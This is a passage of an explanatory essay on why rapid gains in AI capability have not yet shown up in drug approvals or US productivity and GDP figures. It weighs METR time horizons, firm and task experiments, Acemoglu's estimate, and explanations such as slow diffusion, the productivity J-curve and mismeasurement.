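Ordinary drugs: 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 percent reach Phase 3

AI-discovered drugs: 0.85 × 0.40 = 34 percent reach Phase 3

A company would then get about 70 percent more drugs to Phase 3 from the same number of Phase 1 trials. But two dozen molecules is a small sample, and companies may have chosen unusually safe ones. IQVIA (2026), which analyses health data, reports a lower Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent for AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies.

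Drug development as a whole shows no sign yet of speeding up. IQVIA found that total development time had risen to match the longest of the past decade, while success rates across the industry held steady. Dubach (2026) reports that American regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI as of February 2026.

Forethought and Amodei would predict this contrast, since both expected experiments and trials to slow progress in medicine. The contrast also supports Clancy's view that success in one field needn't carry over quickly to others. Some of the new mathematics may eventually help engineers or programmers, but a proof doesn't shorten a trial in which doctors must wait two years to see whether patients survive.

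Clinical trials limit how soon a new drug can reach patients more than they limit how many drugs companies can develop. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, each drug would still take eight years instead of twelve. But if AI also supplied ten times as many good candidates, and companies could find the money, doctors and volunteers to test them all at once, ten times as many drugs would reach patients after eight years. Amodei also expects trials to become shorter, because showing that a drug works takes fewer patients and less time when its benefits are large. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, for example, in about nine months.

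The drugs now in trials are also a poor guide to what current AI can do. The molecules that had completed Phase 2 by early 2026 came from much weaker systems, some of which predate ChatGPT. At the usual pace, drugs designed with help from late-2026 models won't finish their trials until the 2030s.

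## What has happened to the economy as AI has improved

AI models have improved extremely fast since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If better cognition spilled over strongly and quickly into other sectors, the effect should by now be visible in economy-wide figures. The United States is the natural place to look because most of the leading models come from there.

| Measure | Late 2026 | For comparison |
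|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that the best public models complete half the time | Up to 27 hours of human work | About 1 hour in March 2025 |
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025 |
| Cost of reaching a given test score | Falling 13-fold a year | About four times as fast as for DNA sequencing |
| US output per hour | Up 2.4% in a year | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
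| US real GDP | Growing at an annual rate of 4.3% | 3.1% a year since 1947 |

### How solid the capability figures are

The first row shows METR's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 figure.

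The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount also isn't always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that models have almost as little trouble with half-hour tasks as with two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

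A bigger concern is that these tasks may not resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one part of the same update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. Extending the trend implies that the best models in early September could do 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Much of that gap arises because the trend describes the best model anywhere, but the gap is still about 33-fold for the same models. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses.

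The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speedup is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. When Epoch AI gave the two models at the top of its index some of its staff's work in November, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

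The cost figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, in which Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold each year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a real job also requires retries, checks and somebody to approve the result, and these costs probably fall much more slowly.

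Even after large allowances for all these problems, AI has improved enormously in two years. The economic figures in the table are ordinary by comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, revised from the 2.1 percent in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the average since 1947. The current cycle also began three years before ChatGPT was released.

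### Building AI and using it

GDP growth looks more impressive. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in three months. Quarterly rates also vary widely. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) gives rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the fourth.

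AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies can spend money building it, which adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the result. People can also use it to produce more, and only this second effect is a spillover.

A lot of the recent growth came from investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes almost all of the growth in investment to AI. Baker also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to AI, because rising share prices made people feel richer.

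But many of the computers came from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $10 million on servers, of which $8 million pays for imported parts. Investment rises by $10 million and imports by $8 million, so GDP rises by only $2 million. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Two cruder estimates fit this finding. An economist at the investment firm Apollo thinks AI investment recently added 1.3 percentage points to growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) think imports of AI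 equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points.

An imported server has no direct effect on GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. The Russian report is therefore wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding American growth back. Data centre buildings and power stations, which Econbrowser leaves out of its comparison, are mostly domestic and do add to GDP.

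The building boom can also reduce other production. Baker notes reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. GDP growth is therefore a poor measure of how much AI benefits the people who use it. Productivity is a somewhat better measure, but it also includes data centre construction as output.

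### Single tasks

Experiments give a much clearer picture because researchers can choose at random who gets the AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18 percent higher.

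*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent for new agents, while the most experienced agents gained little. In three experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, though with a wide margin of error.

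In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in software they knew well. AI made them 19 percent slower, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The sample was small, and the tools were those of early 2025. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The most lasting lesson may be that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

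### Firms and sectors

Firms are harder to study because those that adopt AI differ from the rest. A well-run firm, for example, may adopt AI early and also grow faster for other reasons. In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment: Evidence from European Firms* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues tried to correct for this using data on more than 12,000 firms. They used the rate of AI use among similar American firms to predict how likely each European firm was to use it. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent, without reducing employment so far.

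Managers themselves report smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

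AI companies may be an exception. According to Newsroom America, METR found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But the published study was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. An AI laboratory is also close to the most favourable workplace for using AI, since its main product is software and its staff know the tools better than anyone.

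The best evidence on whole occupations comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including programming, journalism and teaching, to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the data rule out effects larger than 1 percent.

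Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used similar American surveys to estimate that generative AI had raised output per hour by up to 1.3 percent between its introduction and the middle of 2025. Productivity had also risen further above its earlier trend in industries where workers reported saving more time. This is the most hopeful evidence about large groups of workers, but it depends on people judging their time savings correctly, which METR's programmers did not, and on their using that time productively.

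It is hard to tell from official figures whether AI is helping offices but not factories. Productivity in American manufacturing fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while in companies outside finance it rose by 5.0 percent. But manufacturing productivity had hardly grown between 2007 and 2019 either, so its recent weakness isn't evidence about AI. The 5.0 percent rise partly reflects a different method, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates those companies' output from incomes rather than spending, and their profits rose sharply.

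### How large gains become small ones

A 40 percent gain on one task is consistent with a 3 percent gain over a working week. Suppose an office worker spends a tenth of the week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested. Saving 40 percent of that time saves 4 percent of the week. If half the staff use the AI, the office saves 2 percent of its hours. If half of those saved hours go to checking the AI's work and taking longer breaks, output rises by about 1 percent.

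Some gains from AI disappear because the next stage of the work can't keep up. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may only lengthen the queue for the colleague who reviews it, which is the weak-link problem on a small scale. Other gains come at a competitor's expense. An estate agent who uses AI to write better advertisements may sell more houses, but if every agent does the same, they may sell no more houses in total than before.

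Short experiments on single tasks can also miss gains that take longer to appear. For example, a firm may reorganise so that fewer people have to pass a document back and forth, or it may offer a service that was previously too expensive.

### Acemoglu's sum

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, offered a simple way to get from tasks to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem:

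gain in productivity = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If haircuts account for 1 percent of the economy and become 20 percent cheaper to provide, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same resources. Acemoglu applies this calculation to total factor productivity over ten years. The second column below uses his figures, and the third uses more optimistic ones for illustration.

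| | Acemoglu | More optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | 50% |
| Share of those where using it will pay within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | About 53% | 53% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **10.6%** |
| Average gain per year | 0.07% | 1.0% |

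The 27 percent is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40 percent and the 14 percent in an early version of the customer support study. Acemoglu lowers the total from 0.66 to 0.53 percent because some future tasks will be harder than those in the experiments. Including the investment firms make in response, he expects GDP after ten years to be about 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

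His weakest number is probably the 23 percent. It comes from a study of where replacing human eyes with computer vision would be worth the cost at the time. If the cost of a given level of performance falls even fivefold a year, a use that was far too expensive in 2024 can be cheap by 2027. Bick and colleagues' estimate of up to 1.3 percent in under three years would already be about twice his ten-year total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method with different evidence in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times his result.

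Even the optimistic column adds only about one percentage point to annual growth. That would be a very large effect by historical standards, roughly comparable to the best years of the computer boom, but far below the 10 percent growth that Satya Nadella proposed as a test. Predicting explosive growth requires rejecting the method, not just its inputs. There are reasonable grounds for rejecting it, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for fairly small changes, and the sum leaves out new products, faster research and robots that build more robots. Acemoglu could answer that nobody has yet observed these effects in the statistics, whereas his inputs come from experiments.

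### If spillovers are limited

One explanation of the gap between AI capability and economic growth is that AI will add little more growth. On this view, thinking is one of many inputs to production and the others are scarce, so as thinking gets cheaper, the other inputs soon become what limits production. Acemoglu's figures fit this explanation, as does Vinding's expectation that growth will stay roughly on trend.

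If it is right, American productivity will still be growing at about 2 percent a year in 2030, however high AI's test scores are. Firms that have used AI intensively for years will look only slightly better than similar firms that haven't. AI services will become very cheap, and people will spend a small share of their income on them.

The main objection is that the evidence is old. Nearly all the studies above measured chatbots and assistants from 2023 to 2025, which helped a person with one step at a time. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when the best models could rarely finish an hour-long software task on their own. A system that completes a whole day's work could have a different kind of effect, because it would remove the handovers between steps as well as speed up each step. This objection would no longer be convincing if studies of the 2026 models found equally small effects.

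### If diffusion is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that the speed of AI's economic effects depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Firms need products built for their particular work, staff who can use them, a different internal organisation, and often new laws. These changes can happen only as fast as people and institutions adapt, so a company that announced AGI tomorrow would not cause a sudden jump in the economy.

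Their main evidence comes from earlier technologies, and the standard case is electricity, which the historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't supply half until around 1920. Many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried its power round the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work.

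Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's own capability from its power to change its environment, which depends on what people let it do. A system that could design excellent medical experiments still couldn't do a medical researcher's job if nobody allowed it to experiment on patients. In their view, whether a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI depends as much on the state of the world as on the system itself.

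This explanation predicts that gains will be spread over decades and differ greatly between industries, so software firms should benefit early and hospitals late. It also predicts that how much a country benefits will depend on how well it uses AI, not on whether it has the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that China was at most a year behind in models but much further behind in cloud computing and workforce training, so China's gains could become a useful test of this prediction.

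Electricity may be a misleading precedent, though. To use it, a factory needed cables, motors and often a new building, while a firm that already has computers can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. AI might also speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records and by training the staff. But using a chatbot every day is different from reorganising a company, and the price of AI matters little if the obstacle is a hospital's patient safety committee.

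Slow diffusion doesn't imply that AI's eventual effect will be large. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI might eventually bring 10 percent growth, but that it is far from clear how. They expect long-term growth to depend on the sector that improves least, and they doubt that a shortage of new findings is what limits science. They therefore accept part of the argument for limited spillovers as well as slow diffusion.

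### If early investment hides the gains

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how a valuable technology can make productivity look worse at first. When firms adopt it, they put a lot of work into things that statisticians mostly don't count as output, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. The benefits arrive later, so on a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises steeply, like the letter J.

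Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 10,000 insurance reports a year. It asks 10 of them to spend a year reorganising the work around AI, so output falls to 9,000. The next year all 100 produce reports again, and output rises to 12,000. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 33 percent. Both figures are misleading because the firm also produced a better way of working in the first year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that if official statistics had counted such investments for computers and software, measured American total factor productivity would have been 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017.

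Kristina McElheran and colleagues found some direct evidence for the dip among American manufacturers that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first, particularly in older firms, but some adopters later did better than their competitors. The AI systems were mostly for jobs such as inspection and predicting breakdowns, so the results may not carry over to language models.

On this account, productivity growth should rise noticeably before about 2030, starting with the firms that reorganised earliest. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and an optimist could see this as the beginning of that rise. But the first estimate for the quarter was 3.6 percent, and one quarter is much too short to show a trend.

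Statisticians count a new data centre in full as output, so spending on data centres isn't the hidden investment that the theory describes. They miss the insurance company's year of reorganisation, and nobody knows how much of that is happening. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if productivity disappoints in 2028, its defenders can always say that firms are still investing. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how much working time firms spend on reorganising and check whether those that spend the most later gain the most.

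### If statistics miss the gains

People may already benefit from AI in ways that GDP doesn't record. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement gets help that might have cost $200, and GDP falls if they would otherwise have paid a professional. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money it would take for them to go without generative AI for a month. The answers imply that it was worth about $97 billion to its users in 2024, beyond what they paid.

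That was only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. Syverson made the same objection in 2017, when he argued that the hidden benefits of free internet services were real but far too small to explain an earlier slowdown in productivity.

The correction for inflation is another possible source of error. If a subscription costs $20 both this year and next, but the model behind it becomes far better, its price has really fallen. Suppose households spend 0.1 percent of GDP on such subscriptions, the true price falls 13-fold in a year, and the statistics miss it completely. Growth would then be too low by roughly:

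0.1% × ln(13) ≈ 0.26 percentage points

This is an upper estimate for that amount of spending, because few people value a chatbot in proportion to its score on science questions. The error also doesn't arise in the same way when firms use AI. If a builder uses AI to build more houses, the houses appear in GDP whether or not anyone measures the AI correctly.

If mismeasurement is the main explanation, GDP growth will stay unremarkable, but people should have more free time, recover faster from illness or give up paid services without missing them. Later revisions to price statistics should also raise estimates of past growth. Surveys could detect much of this, but none has yet found benefits on the scale of the improvement in AI models.

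### What the figures can rule out

The four explanations are compatible with each other, and some of each is probably true. National figures can't separate them yet because a moderate effect would be very hard to see. Suppose productivity growth typically strays about 1 percentage point from its average each year. For a steady extra half point to be twice as large as the expected error in the average, one needs 16 years of data:

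0.5 = 2 × 1 ÷ √16

An extra 5 percentage points of growth would be obvious within a year. The American figures therefore rule out anything like explosive growth from AI so far, but they don't rule out an extra half a point. If Acemoglu's estimates are right, the effect would be too small to detect in these figures. The revision from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, published a month after the first estimate, was about as large as the effect he expects AI to have on GDP over three years.

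AI capability has clearly improved since 2024 without a matching rise in economic growth, which is further evidence against the identity claim. But it is very weak evidence about how large AI's effect on growth will eventually be. An observer in 1900 who compared excellent electric motors with disappointing factories would have been right to distinguish motors from growth, but wrong to conclude that electricity would never matter much to industry.
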